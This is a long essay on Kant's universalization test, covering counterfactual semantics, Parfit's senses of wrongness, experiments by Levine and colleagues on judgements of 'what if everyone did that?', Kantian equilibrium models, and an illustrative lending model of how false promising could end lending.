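Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the best-known answer, which compares possible worlds. In *Conditionals*, Uzquiano describes the idea as a "minimal departure" from the actual world. To evaluate U > K, we take the world that differs from ours only as much as it must for every needy borrower to lie, and check whether lenders there stop accepting promises. In Goodman's example, we keep the oxygen because removing it would be a needless change.

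An added detail can also reverse the answer, because it changes which world is closest. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who would have won a race if she had been an Olympic athlete, would have lost if she had also had a broken leg, and would have won even with the broken leg if her opponents had been snails. Likewise, lenders might stop accepting promises if every needy borrower lied, but not if courts also took repayments straight from wages.

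For Kant's test, though, the closest world may be the wrong one. The world most like ours in which all needy borrowers lie could be one in which they began this morning, no lender has noticed, and lending has not yet collapsed. Rawls avoided this result by requiring that the lying be permanent and publicly known, but such a world differs from ours more than it needs to for all needy borrowers to lie. Anyone who applies the test therefore has to decide which similarities to our world count.

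In ordinary conversation, the context decides which answer is correct. The encyclopedia takes an example from W. V. Quine about Caesar commanding in the Korean War. We may say that he would have used the atom bomb if we are discussing his ruthlessness, or catapults if we are discussing the weapons he knew. A Kantian can say that the test supplies its own context, in which human psychology stays as it is and the lying is long established. That seems reasonable, but it leaves open what happens to the courts, and two careful people could make different assumptions about them and reach opposite verdicts without either making a factual error.

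There may also be no single closest world. Suppose two worlds are equally close to ours. In one, lenders refuse everyone who offers only a promise. In the other, they still lend to such people but charge high interest to cover their losses.

Lewis counts U > K as true only if K holds in all the closest worlds. Here K holds in only one of the two, so it is false that lenders would stop accepting promises and also false that they would continue. We can say only that they might do either. Stalnaker assumes that there is always exactly one closest world, so one of the two "would" statements must be true. When nothing about our world determines which world is closest, he treats it as indeterminate which statement is true.

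A programmer who relied on Lewis's account would have to be careful about how she worded the rule:

- If the rule forbids a maxim whenever the practice would collapse, the false promise passes.
- If it permits a maxim only when the practice would survive, the false promise fails.

The two wordings look equivalent, and they are as long as the closest worlds agree.

When several worlds tie for closest, the fact-relative view has no clear answer only if the agent succeeds in some of them and fails in others. Hooker's cheating student loses one of his reasons whether grades become meaningless or the school cracks down, so his plan fails even if there is no fact about which would happen.

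Ties don't favor the other side either. If there is no fact about whether lenders would stop accepting promises, a well-informed borrower cannot rationally be confident either way. But he can rationally believe that they *might* continue, and Hooker and Kim's formula requires only a possibility, so his maxim would pass.

### What Kant's texts support

Kant calls maxims subjective principles and contrasts them with objective principles, on which every rational being ought to act. He says in the *Groundwork* that the two would coincide if reason infallibly determined a being's will. Human beings also have impulses and limited knowledge, so their maxims can depart from what reason requires.

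That settles where the maxim comes from, but not whose forecast to use in testing it. Samuel Kahn (2014), in *The Interconnection of Willing and Believing in Kant's and Kantian Ethics*, finds two principles in Kant's text that can give different verdicts when people hold false beliefs. One is to conform your actions to universal law. The other is the Formula of Universal Law, which concerns what you *could will*, and that depends on what you believe. Kahn mentions Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle and could will to do so only because he did not know it was impossible.

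Kahn applies this to Kant's example of a man who considers suicide, out of self-love, because he expects more pain than pleasure from life. The man finds a contradiction in willing his maxim as a law of nature if he believes that the purpose of self-love is to further life, but not if he believes that its purpose is to obtain pleasure and avoid pain. Two people could therefore test the same maxim in the same circumstances and get different results. Kahn in effect treats the Formula of Universal Law as belief-relative and the duty to conform to universal law as fact-relative, though he does not use these terms, which are Parfit's.

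Kahn considers an objection based on two senses of "want". Suppose you say you want to go to the lounge because you think there is candy there. I know that somebody has moved it to the copy room, so I say that you really want to go to the copy room. According to the objection, perhaps Kant is likewise concerned with what people would *rationally* will, regardless of what their mistakes lead them to will. Kahn replies that this would be circular, because the Formula of Universal Law is supposed to tell us what it is rational to will. His reply works if "rationally" means "in accordance with the moral law", but not against someone who only wants to correct the agent's beliefs about lenders, since we can say what the evidence supports without using the formula.

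Kant's most direct remark on mistakes comes much later, in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, part of the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he says that there is "no such thing as an erring conscience". In the next sentence he grants that one can err "in the objective judgement whether something is a duty or not", so he is not claiming that a sincere person always gets his duty right. His claim is that a person cannot be wrong about whether he has compared the act with his practical reason at all. Kahn compares this function of conscience to the bell on a microwave, which rings when the oven has finished, whether or not the soup is hot.

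Commentators disagree about how much else conscience does. Kahn thinks it also judges whether a person has done his duty and taken enough care in working out what it was. *An erring conscience is an absurdity* (2019) argues instead that around 1790 Kant began to treat conscience as a purely second-order capacity, which would help explain why he says in earlier lectures that conscience can err. The disagreement matters little here, because neither reading makes people infallible about their duties. Kahn says in *Kant's Theory of Conscience* that Kant's denial of an erring conscience has no bearing on whether people can be mistaken about right and wrong.

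In the same passage, Kant says that when a man is conscious of having followed his conscience, nothing more can be required of him as regards guilt or innocence, though he must still enlighten his understanding about what his duty is. So Kant distinguishes guilt, which depends on a man's conscience, from duty, which he can sincerely get wrong. A man's belief therefore does not settle what his duty is. This counts against a purely belief-relative view of duty, but it leaves open whether duty depends on the facts or on what the evidence supports.

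Kant never says how his formula can depend on what people believe while duty does not. Kahn offers three ways to close the gap and finds some support for each in Kant:

- Nobody is ever mistaken. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant writes that what duty is "is plain of itself to everyone".
- People do make mistakes, but in ethics a person who follows his conscience has done all he ought to do.
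- Nobody can be innocently mistaken about natural obligations, which reason makes known to everyone, but people can be about acquired ones. Kant suggests this in his lectures on ethics.

The first of these is hard to believe about any duty that depends on a forecast, because sensible people often disagree about forecasts. The second concerns guilt, so it does not help someone who is still deciding what to do. Kahn calls the third an intermediate position. As examples of violations, he gives the crimes of Himmler and the SS for natural obligations and chewing with one's mouth open in a restaurant for acquired ones. A duty not to lie to lenders is presumably a natural obligation, so a borrower could not innocently believe that universal lying would do no harm. Duties that arise from local customs would leave more room for innocent mistakes. But Kant also says in his lectures that the two kinds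 of obligation are hard to tell apart.

### One maxim, four forecasts

Restaurant bookings are a local custom of this kind. Suppose Nadia is writing a program that reserves tables for its users. She considers the maxim of booking tables at several restaurants whenever a user has not decided where to eat, and using only one of them, so that the user is sure of getting a table. If every diner booked this way, restaurants would have many empty tables. They might put up with this, or they might stop honouring bookings and seat people as they arrive, which would defeat the maxim's purpose.

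In each of the four cases below, Nadia predicts that restaurants would keep honouring bookings, and she installs the rule. The cases differ in the contents of a report on her desk about a trial in a similar city, and in how restaurants in her own city would respond. She reads and believes the report in the two careful cases, and never opens it in the two careless ones.

| Case | What the report supports | What would happen | Belief-relative | Evidence-relative | Fact-relative |
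|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and correct | Bookings survive | Bookings survive | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Careful but mistaken | Bookings survive | Bookings collapse | Permissible | Permissible | Wrong |
| Careless and mistaken | Bookings collapse | Bookings collapse | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| Careless but lucky | Bookings collapse | Bookings survive | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |

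The belief-relative verdict stays the same because Nadia's belief does. The other two standards give different verdicts from each other only when the report is misleading, so if good evidence always pointed to the truth, it would make no difference which of those two she used.

*Parfit on Moral Concepts* (2011) summarizes a similar set of medical cases from Parfit. In one, a doctor gives a patient a treatment that is almost certain to kill. He believes without justification that it will save the patient, and it does. He is like the lucky Nadia, and few of us would want him as our doctor.

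The table leaves out one kind of carelessness. Suppose the unopened report had supported Nadia's guess. Installing the rule would then be permissible relative to the evidence, because Parfit's definition concerns what the available evidence supports, not whether she used it. Hooker and Kim's principle would also permit it if the report counts as part of her evidence. The principle requires that she *can* rationally believe bookings would survive, and she can, even though she only guessed.

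### Guidance, blame and permission

The Philosophers' Magazine quotes Parfit as saying that we ought to use "wrong" in all these senses, and that if we do not, we may "needlessly disagree". Some of the dispute over mistaken agents is probably needless in this way. Two people are both right if one says that the careful but mistaken Nadia did wrong, meaning that her rule would defeat its purpose if everyone followed it, and the other says that she did nothing wrong, meaning that she had no way of knowing this.

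The fact-relative standard is the least suited to judging blame. By that standard, Nadia did nothing wrong in the case where she was careless but lucky, and did wrong in the case where she was careless and mistaken, although she behaved identically in both and only the restaurants differed. According to *Parfit on Moral Concepts*, Parfit endorses what he calls the Kantian view, that how much blame a person deserves does not depend on luck. He finds it more plausible than a "semi-Kantian" view on which a doctor who tries to kill his patient deserves somewhat more blame if he succeeds.

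The essay goes too far when it concludes from this that the fact-relative sense has no independent moral standing and that a bad outcome is just bad luck. If luck is irrelevant to blame, it follows only that we should not use the fact-relative standard for blame. The restaurants want to know whether everybody could follow Nadia's rule, and her sincerity is irrelevant to that question. Kahn draws a similar contrast within Kant's philosophy. In Kant's theory of law, the standpoint of a judge who represents everyone is the one that counts, so a court can hold a person legally responsible whatever he intended.

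The real disagreement between the two sides is about guidance, because a person who is deciding needs one answer. A defender of fact-relative verdicts says that Nadia should try to find out whether bookings would survive, and that she uses evidence to do this, just as a doctor uses a blood test to identify an illness that does not itself depend on the test.

Parfit's example of the trapped miners is a problem for this answer. A flood threatens a hundred miners, who are all in one of two shafts, and the rescuers have no idea which. Closing the first gate saves everyone if the miners are in the first shaft, and nobody otherwise. Closing the second gate does the reverse. Closing a third saves ninety of the miners wherever they are. The rescuers ought to close the third gate, although they know that this is not the best act given all the facts. So what they should do is not simply their best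 guess at the fact-relative answer. *Parfit on Moral Concepts* reports that Parfit then turns to "expectabilism", which judges acts by which outcomes are expectably best.

The miners example is a weaker objection to a universalization test. Closing the third gate makes sense because losing ten miners is much better than losing a hundred, and that comparison requires outcomes to be better or worse by degrees. Kant's test only sorts maxims into those that pass and those that fail. If Nadia knew that booking several tables would fail and booking one would pass, she would have no reason to book several. The example therefore shows that, in general, guidance can differ from fact-relative verdicts, but under Kant's test the two would differ only if some failures were worse than others.

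A simpler objection does apply. The careful but mistaken Nadia can follow the instruction "install the rule only if bookings would in fact survive" only by reading the report and believing it, which she has already done. The fact-relative standard adds nothing to guide her. Its defenders can accept this and say that a standard may be true even if people sometimes cannot apply it. But then a program that acts on Nadia's behalf needs a second, evidence-relative rule for acting on the evidence it has.

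### Does judging by belief reward ignorance?

If permissibility depends on what people believe, people who want more freedom to act have a reason to learn less. A company that wanted its program to book several tables could tell its staff not to read about the effects of doing so. This objection succeeds against the belief-relative verdicts in the table, since Nadia gets the same favourable verdict whether or not she opens the report.

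Hooker and Kim avoid that result by requiring rational belief, which excludes the most obvious kind of wilful ignorance. If it is clear from the report on her desk that bookings would collapse, Nadia cannot rationally assume otherwise just because she has kept the report closed.

But suppose she cancels the trial before anybody can write a report. She then has no report to ignore, and with so little evidence, it may not be irrational for her to expect that restaurants would cope. So whether rational belief excludes wilful ignorance depends on how much counts as her evidence. The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes the evidence available from the evidence available *to her*. To avoid judging her more leniently because she arranged not to know, a defender of rational belief could adopt a broad standard that includes whatever she could easily have found out.

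The fact-relative view seems to do better because its verdict doesn't depend on her state of mind. Her rule is wrong if bookings would collapse, whatever she did to avoid finding out. But if bookings would survive, the rule is not wrong on this view, even though she cancelled the trial to protect herself. Both sides therefore need a separate duty to find out, which Kant supplies when he says that a man must enlighten his understanding.

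We could also apply the universalization test to the decision not to look. Nadia's maxim would be to skip any check that might rule out what she wants to do, so that she can later say she did not know. If everyone did this, people would presumably stop accepting "I didn't know" from anybody who could have checked, and the excuse would no longer protect her. Like the borrower, she depends on trust that would disappear if everyone adopted her maxim. The argument does not cover a programmer who skips the check just to save money, because he isn't counting on an excuse.

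Kahn considers the suggestion that people's choices about what to believe are also subject to the test, and says that it misses his point. Once a person has formed her beliefs, they partly determine what she can will, even if she was at fault in forming them. On his reading, Nadia may have been wrong to cancel the trial, but her booking rule can still pass the test. That result is acceptable if the question is what to blame her for, but less so to the restaurants that have to deal with the rule.

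## Asking how badly things would go instead of whether the maxim defeats itself

The restaurants in Nadia's city care how many tables would sit empty if every diner booked the way her program does, and have little reason to care whether her booking maxim defeats its own purpose. Many people who ask "What if everybody did that?" seem to have this kind of harm in mind. To answer them, a forecaster has to predict how many people would act on the maxim and how much better or worse off everyone would be.

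In 1955 the philosopher Marcus Singer stated this idea as the generalization argument: if it would be disastrous or undesirable for everyone to do something, nobody ought to do it. *The Generalization Argument Defended* divides it into two premises. The first is that if it would be disastrous for everyone to do something, *not everyone* ought to do it, and the argument works without a stronger prohibition. The second is that if not everyone ought to do something, no one ought to do it without adequate justification. This allows for exceptions, so although it would be disastrous if nobody voted, a woman in labour on election day is justified in staying away.

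### When one act does nothing

*Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* describes Molly, who thinks Stephen would make a better president than Leopold but finds it inconvenient to vote. Her vote will almost certainly not decide the election, so if she considers only the effects of her own act, she should stay at home. But if enough of Stephen's supporters decided this way, he could lose.

We cannot work out the harm of a universal practice by multiplying the harm of one act. The economist Roy Harrod made this point about lying in 1936. He thought a million lies might destroy much more than a million times as much confidence as one lie.

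David Lyons, in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965), argued that such thresholds do not make the generalization argument's verdicts differ from those we reach by considering one person's act. The effect of Molly's act depends on how many others vote, so a full description of it must say that she is staying at home *when enough others are voting anyway*. If everyone did only that, Stephen would still win, because once too many people stayed at home, the description would no longer fit. Described fully, her act gets the same verdict whether we ask about everyone or only about her. Other philosophers have disputed Lyons's argument, partly over how to count the effects of crossing a threshold.

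Unlike the name "John Doe" in Singh's example, Lyons's extra detail explains why Molly's act is harmless, and it may well be her real reason. But on Hooker and Kim's test, the same detail can count against her. If every supporter with that reason stayed at home, there would no longer be enough others voting.

### John and the new hook

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, tested how people judge such cases. Participants read about John, one of twenty vacationers who fish in a lake. A powerful new hook becomes available. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John would like to use it, and he has spoken to all the others and knows that none of them will.

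The researchers varied why the others did not use the hook. In one version, they had enough fish and liked the leisurely pace. In the other, all nineteen wanted to use it but decided against it because they worried about the fish. John's act has the same effect in both versions, yet 76% of participants found it acceptable when nobody else was interested and only 44% when everybody was. These figures come from about 600 people, after the researchers excluded nearly 400 who failed control questions. Stories about mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams gave similar results.

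Levine and colleagues think that many participants imagined everyone *feeling free* to use the hook, rather than everyone using it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone already feels free to become one and few people want to. The relevant number is therefore how many people would act if they thought it permissible, as when Parfit supposes that everyone is permitted to act. In the experiment, John learns this number by asking.

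Their formula compares a world where nobody acts with a world where everyone who is interested does:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

- P(acceptable) is the probability that a person judges the act acceptable.
- nᵢ is the number of people who would act if they felt free to.
- U(n) is total welfare when *n* people act.
- τ sets how strongly a difference in welfare affects the judgement.
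- β sets which way people lean when the two worlds are about equally good.

Suppose the fish in a lake can survive five users of the new hook. Each user gains one unit of welfare and nobody else loses anything. With a sixth user the fish die out, and total welfare falls to 20 units below its starting point however many people are fishing. Let τ be 0.2 and β be 0. The table compares the formula with two rival models based on the difference John himself makes. In one, only John acts, and in the other, everyone else who is interested has already started.

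| People interested, including John | Change in welfare if all of them acted | Acceptable: universalization | Acceptable: only John acts | Acceptable: the others have started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 5 | +5 | 73% | 55% | 55% |
| 6 | −20 | 2% | 55% | 1% |
| 10 | −20 | 2% | 55% | 50% |

The universalization column drops at the sixth interested person and stays low. The last column also drops but then recovers, because a tenth user does no further harm once the fish are dead. Participants disapproved when all nineteen others were interested, which is far beyond the threshold, and neither rival model predicts that disapproval.

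Another explanation is that participants saw nineteen people refusing the hook and inferred a social norm against it. To test this, Levine and colleagues told 250 people that everyone else was interested in the hook but would refuse it out of loyalty to traditional fishing. In one version the fish population would collapse if more than five people used the hook, and in the other no number of users would harm it. A norm of traditional fishing would be equally strong in both versions, but 93% of participants accepted John's use of the hook when there was no threshold and 51% when there was one.

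These results also count against *The true function of the generalization argument* (2008), which claims that people use "What if everyone did x?" only against those who break current institutional rules. John's town has no rule against the hook, yet 86% of a separate group endorsed the explanation that using it was wrong because of what would happen if everyone did it. Only 25% endorsed the explanation about harming someone.

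### John's purpose or everyone's welfare

So far the practical reading of Kant would explain the answers just as well. John wants more fish, and he would not get them if everyone who wanted the hook used it. The third study separates the two explanations by giving John a tour boat. A new motor oil would raise his profits, and the fishermen could profit from it too, but the fish would die if too many people used it. John's tours would do just as well without fish, so everyone's using the oil would not defeat his purpose.

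His maxim therefore does not defeat itself. When a separate group rated the outcomes, 90% said that John would be no less likely to achieve his goal if everyone used the oil, but only 14% thought the fishermen would be no worse off. The moral judgements still followed the earlier pattern, with about 71% finding John's act acceptable when the fishermen were not interested in the oil and 42% when they were.

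This is good evidence that these participants cared about more than whether John's plan would work, but it does not show that they added up everyone's welfare. They may instead have imagined what John and the fishermen would agree to, a possibility Levine and colleagues leave open.

### How many people universalize

In a fourth study, each participant judged John's use of the hook at six levels of interest. Of these participants, 55% always found it acceptable and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answers, mainly at the threshold, whether the researchers placed it at four to seven users or at ten to thirteen. Levine and colleagues fitted their formula only to this 27%, so the close fit describes how these people's judgements vary, not how common such people are. The gap between 76% and 44% in the first fishing experiment suggests that they make up about a third.

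The formula fitted better when the researchers replaced the damage described in the story with the damage that another group of readers expected, so people can judge by their own forecast even when they are given one. About 15% of the readers in that group thought even a single user would make things worse, although the story said otherwise.

In the fifth study, Levine and colleagues tested 191 children aged four to eleven, recruited on Boston Common. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had held that people reach this kind of reasoning only as adults, and usually only after training in philosophy. One story was about Jimmy, who wants to take a rock for his collection from a stone path that children walk home on. In one version, no other child wants a rock. In the other, they all do but leave the path alone to keep it intact.

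The children were more likely to say "okay" when only Jimmy was interested. The data were five to six times as likely if the two versions differed as if they did not, and the researchers found no effect of age. But when children heard two stories, one of each kind, about 79% gave the same answer to both. Among the rest, 26 changed in the predicted direction and 11 in the opposite one. The effect is small, and Levine and colleagues advise caution because they did not check the children's understanding as fully as the adults'.

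### Simulating a world without queues

All these participants learned from the story when the fish would die. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) left the prediction to their participants. In their video game, eight characters queue to collect water and carry it back to a bucket. One character leaves the queue and heads straight for the water. The researchers made 39 maps, some of which let every character do the same without trouble, while others had a single well or a narrow path where the characters would block each other.

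A program computes the universalized world instead of deriving it from an axiom. Each simulated character plans the shortest route to the water, treating the others as obstacles, and replans after every step. The characters move in their original queue order, which prevents collisions, and a little randomness keeps them from getting stuck forever. The program averages five runs for each map and compares the total time with the time needed if everyone had waited.

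Fifty participants estimated how much better or worse off everyone would be if everyone felt free to leave the queue. Their average estimates correlated with the program's at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. Another 49 judged whether the character who left the queue had acted acceptably. A statistical model that combined the simulation with the actual effects of the one queue-jumper correlated with these judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.84 without the simulation. So imagining the universalized world helps explain the judgements, though the actual effects explain most of what the model captures. Nobody condemned every case of queue-jumping. The simulation helped to predict the individual judgements of 64% of participants.

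The experiment also found a fault in people's forecasts. Estimates for the same map changed with how the one queue-jump they had watched turned out, although this should hardly affect what would happen if everyone left the queue. The program has a different weakness, which is that its characters do not anticipate each other's routes as people would. A follow-up, *How do People Universalize?*, therefore compares simulations that vary in how thoroughly the characters plan and in how far each one reasons about the others' reasoning. (Researchers have tested language models on shared resources as well.)

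### Two economic versions

Economists have built similar reasoning into models of choice, except that each person considers his *own* payoff in a world where others act as he does. Suppose you and a neighbour share a small lake that can survive one new hook but not two. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is your neighbour's.

| | Neighbour keeps the old hook | Neighbour uses the new hook |
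|---|---|---|
| You keep the old hook | 4, 4 | 4, 5 |
| You use the new hook | 5, 4 | 2, 2 |

If you are selfish, you will use the new hook whenever you expect your neighbour not to, because 5 is more than 4.

John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium, in its simplest form, is the action that each person would most like everyone to take. You compare only the two cells in which both of you do the same thing, and since 4 is more than 2, you keep the old hook, whatever you expect your neighbour to do. This avoids ruin, but one new hook would bring the two of you 9 in total instead of 8. You could share the gain by using the new hook in alternate weeks, for an average of 4.5 each, but only if the modeller had included taking turns among the options. The list of options matters here as the wording of a maxim does in Kant's test.

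Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull allow people to be Kantian to a degree. A person in their model gives weight κ, between 0 and 1, to the payoff he would get if others acted as he does, and weight 1 − κ to the payoff he expects. Suppose your neighbour will keep the old hook. Keeping yours is worth 4. Using the new hook is worth 5 if he keeps the old one and 2 if he switches too, so you value it at 5(1 − κ) + 2κ, or 5 − 3κ, which is less than 4 if κ is more than one third. With κ at 0.2 you use the new hook, and with κ at 0.5 you keep the old one, even though using the new one would harm nobody.

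Muñoz-Sobrado (2025), in *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity*, applies these preferences to tax. A citizen decides how much income to report, knowing that his own payment makes no noticeable difference to public services. He reports

income + (t/c)(κφ − 1)

where t is the tax rate, c is the strength of enforcement, and φ is what each unit of revenue is worth to citizens. Take an income of 1, with t at 0.3 and c at 0.6. A selfish citizen, whose κ is 0, reports 0.5. A citizen with κ at 0.4 reports 0.75 if revenue pays for services worth 1.25 per unit. If the rulers keep the money and citizens get back only a third of it, he reports about 0.57.

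In the model, this gives even selfish rulers a reason to provide services, because citizens who imagine everyone paying taxes will then report more income. Muñoz-Sobrado illustrates the idea with the Nordic countries and Botswana, but derives the results mathematically and does not test them on tax data.

### Bad outcomes and contradictions

A Kantian can object that these models test for something else, because a bad outcome is not a contradiction. The tour operator can will a world in which everyone uses the oil and the fish die. That world is worse, but his boat still makes money in it, so his maxim passes the practical test unless the loss of the fish defeats some purpose that every rational agent has.

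The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose a secret police force pays for tips, and a man invents one to collect the reward. If everyone who wanted the reward did this, the police would stop paying, so his maxim defeats itself. Yet people might be much better off without paid informers.

Comparing outcomes also makes the verdict depend on amounts that don't matter in Kant's test. If the oil were profitable enough, the total gain could exceed the fishermen's losses, and a test that added up welfare would let everyone use it. The share of people who adopt the rule matters too. Brad Hooker (a different philosopher from John Hooker) judges moral codes by their expected value when 90% of people have internalized them. As *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* explains, he avoids 100% because nobody would then need deterring, so rules about punishment would have drawbacks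 and no benefits. But critics find 90% arbitrary. In the lake with twenty fishermen, a rule that lets anyone use the new hook does some good if a quarter of them adopt it and use the hook, but ruins the lake if they all do. Lending presumably has a threshold too, but it would be harder to find.

Levine and colleagues can reply that they are describing how people judge and don't claim to interpret Kant. They don't say that universalization is the only or even the main way people make moral judgements. If the practical reading is a claim about which maxims are permissible, the tour-boat study doesn't count against Korsgaard, since participants may have applied a different principle or made a mistake. The study would matter more to someone who defended the practical reading by claiming that it captures what ordinary people mean by "What if everybody did that?"

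The experiments cannot show which test is correct, because people's reasoning may be unsound. They could help a designer who wants a machine to give verdicts that people will recognize, but she would still have to decide which people to follow. In the study with six levels of interest, the largest group of participants always let John use the hook, although both tests would have forbidden it once enough of the others wanted to use it too.

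## Would universal false promising end promising?

Lending can survive a few liars, just as the lake could survive a few people using the new hooks. Whether Kant's borrower fails the test depends on how many people would lie if everyone adopted his maxim, and on how lenders would respond. Olson's axiom puts the breaking point at a single false promise and Singh's puts it at everyone lying, but the breaking point for real lenders is an empirical question.

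In 1957 the philosopher Jonathan Harrison questioned Kant's examples in an article in the *Philosophical Quarterly*. Swoyer (1983), in *Kantian Derivations*, lists him among the critics who regard Kant's assumptions about promising as contingent, meaning that they could have been false. Harrison's doubts and later versions of them come to this:

- Few people are in need at once, so most promises would still be honest.
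- Many breaches would go unnoticed.
- Lenders who had been cheated would forget.
- Some lenders would take the risk anyway.

Swoyer argues that Kant's derivations have no empirical premises, and that Kant's conclusions are therefore more general than people often suppose. If the background assumptions were necessary truths, the duty not to make false promises would hold unconditionally. But Swoyer grants in a note that it seems to be an empirical question whether people have needs they believe only a false promise could meet. The arithmetic of lending raises several more empirical questions.

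### A lending model

The following model is only an illustration, and its figures are invented. Each applicant asks for a loan of 100 and promises to repay it with interest. A share q of the applicants never repays anything. The lender cannot tell them apart from the others, has no other costs, and competes with other lenders, so she charges just enough to break even. For each unit she lends, she can expect to get back (1 − q)(1 + r), where r is the interest rate. Setting this equal to 1 gives

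r = q/(1 − q)

If 10% of applicants never repay, the lender breaks even at an interest rate of 0.1/0.9, or 11.1%. If a hundred applicants borrow 100 each, the ninety honest ones pay 1,000 in interest in total, which covers the 1,000 that the other ten took.

Honest borrowers will pay interest only up to some limit, say 25%. The lender needs that rate when q is 20%, so lending stops once q exceeds 20%. In general, if honest borrowers refuse to pay more than L, lending can continue until q exceeds L/(1 + L). Liars will accept any rate because they will never pay the interest, so raising the rate drives away only honest borrowers.

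Sesardić imagines a world in which 20% of promises are deceitful and nobody can tell which. He argues that a person would still be entitled to trust each promise with a probability of 0.8. He is right about belief, but a lender must also cover her losses from broken promises. If honest borrowers would pay no more than 10% interest, she would lose money on average once more than 9.1% of promises were deceitful. At 20%, she would have to turn away the applicants whom Sesardić thinks she may trust.

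### Replies to the four doubts

A lender meets only people who ask her for money, and most of them are in need, so the first doubt is wrong to compare the needy with the whole population. In a town of 1,000 adults, thirty might be short of money and forty might ask for loans, including all thirty. If everyone in need lies, only 3% of the town's adults are liars, but q is 75% and the lender would have to charge 300% interest.

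This is a good reply for small loans to people in trouble. It is weaker for lending in general, because families also borrow to buy houses and firms to buy machines, and few of them are in distress.

As for breaches going unnoticed, Singh says that if everyone adopted the maxim, everyone would notice that people who are short of money promise falsely. It would be enough for lenders to notice that they had not been repaid, which they can do by counting their money when a loan is due. A lender may blame her losses on bad harvests and never suspect that anybody lied, but she needs the same interest rate either way, because q is the share of people who do not repay, whatever their reasons. Lending can therefore end without the public knowledge that Rawls assumes.

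A small lender could be slow to notice moderate lying. If she makes five loans and 10% of applicants lie, she has a 59% chance of seeing no default. If half the applicants lie, that chance falls to 3%.

One of Sesardić's counterexamples is that people pay mediums who promise messages from dead relatives, although no medium can keep such a promise. He asks why promising in general should break down more easily. One reason is that a lender knows on the due date whether she has been repaid, whereas a medium's client has no good way to check whether the message was real.

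Even if a lender forgets her losses, she has less money to lend. Suppose she keeps charging 11.1% interest when half her borrowers lie. She gets back about 56 for every 100 she lends, so if she starts with 100 and relends whatever she gets back, she has about 5 left after five rounds. Trusting newcomers may take her place, but they will run out of money in the same way. The steady supply of trusting children that Sesardić describes helps little here, because children seldom have money to lend.

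Sesardić's best evidence that some people would take the risk anyway is the email in which an African prince offers millions to anyone who helps him recover money from a bank account. Most people know that nobody ever receives the millions, yet a report Sesardić cites, by Ultrascan AGI, put losses from such scams at over $12 billion in 2013. He also quotes Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, who explains that the absurd story puts off everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer wastes no time on people who would see through him later. Sesardić suggests that false promisers could use the same trick in a world where hardly anybody trusted promises.

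This is a problem for the logical reading, because promises still exist if even one person accepts them. The practical reading is safer, since it depends on whether this particular borrower would get his money. If a thousand needy people were competing for ten gullible lenders with one loan each, he would have a 1% chance. A scammer can make a living at those odds by sending huge numbers of emails, but they are too low for a man who needs a loan by Friday. However, nobody has said how low his chance must be for the maxim to fail.

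### How ten liars can drive out ninety honest borrowers

Honest borrowers will not all accept the same maximum interest rate. Suppose a hundred people apply for loans and ten of them falsely promise to repay. Of the ninety honest applicants, half will pay at most 10% interest and the other half at most 20%.

| Honest applicants | False applicants | Rate the lender needs | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
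| 90 | 10 | 11.1% | The 45 with a limit of 10% leave |
| 45 | 10 | 22.2% | The 45 with a limit of 20% leave |
| 0 | 10 | No rate is enough | Lending stops |

Each departure raises the share of liars among those who remain, which raises the rate and drives out more of the honest applicants. Economists call this unravelling. The outcome is very sensitive to the figures. If only nine of the hundred applicants were liars, the lender would need to charge 9.9%, nobody would leave, and the liars would get their money. They would also get it if there were ten of them but the second group were willing to pay up to 25%, because the lender could then continue at 22.2%.

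The economist George Akerlof described the process in "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970). The seller of a used car knows whether it is good and the buyer does not, so the buyer offers a price that reflects average quality. At that price, some owners of good cars keep them. This lowers the average quality of the cars on sale, so buyers offer less and more owners withdraw, until in the worst case nobody trades at all. Akerlof pointed out that dishonesty harms the buyers who are cheated and also drives out honest business. In the lending model, this second harm falls on the ninety people who would have repaid their loans but can't get them.

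### When "I will repay" carries no information

Kant says that people would laugh at false promises as vain pretences. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyse how much a listener can learn from a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's. In their model, an informed Sender sends a message to a Receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Sending the message does not itself reduce the Sender's payoff. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) explain that the Receiver has a reason to interpret the message in light of the Sender's bias.

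Sobel and Crawford show that in equilibrium the Sender reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. For example, a builder who would like a slightly bigger job than the owner wants might tell her truthfully that the damage is minor, moderate or severe, but she could not rely on anything more exact. Messages can be more informative when the two want similar things. If their interests are far enough apart, only one range is left, covering every possibility, so the Receiver learns nothing from the message.

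Honest borrowers and liars both want the loan, so if anyone can say "I will repay" without penalty, every applicant will say it and the lender learns nothing from hearing it. Kant is right that such promises would be empty, but the lender may laugh at them and lend anyway. If her accounts show that 90% of applicants repay, she can charge 11.1% to break even and ignore what they say. If half the applicants were lying, she could still lend without believing their promises, but she would need to charge 100%, which honest people who were desperate enough might pay. Olson's axiom B2, under which a promise brings in money only if the listener believes it, would then be false.

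In the actual world, conscience, concern for reputation, and the risk of being sued may deter people from making false promises. If everyone in need adopts the false-promise maxim, conscience no longer deters them. Reputation and the courts still may, unless the forecaster has a reason to think that they would collapse too.

### "When in need" and "whenever it pays"

The wording of the maxim determines who lies, and therefore q. Kant's borrower lies when he believes himself to be short of money. Sesardić quotes other philosophers who test different maxims. Alasdair MacIntyre's precept is that I may always break a promise when it is in my interest. Peter Singer's version is to make false promises when it suits you, while Roger Scruton begins with the universal breaking of promises. They all conclude that promising would end, but they describe worlds with different numbers of liars.

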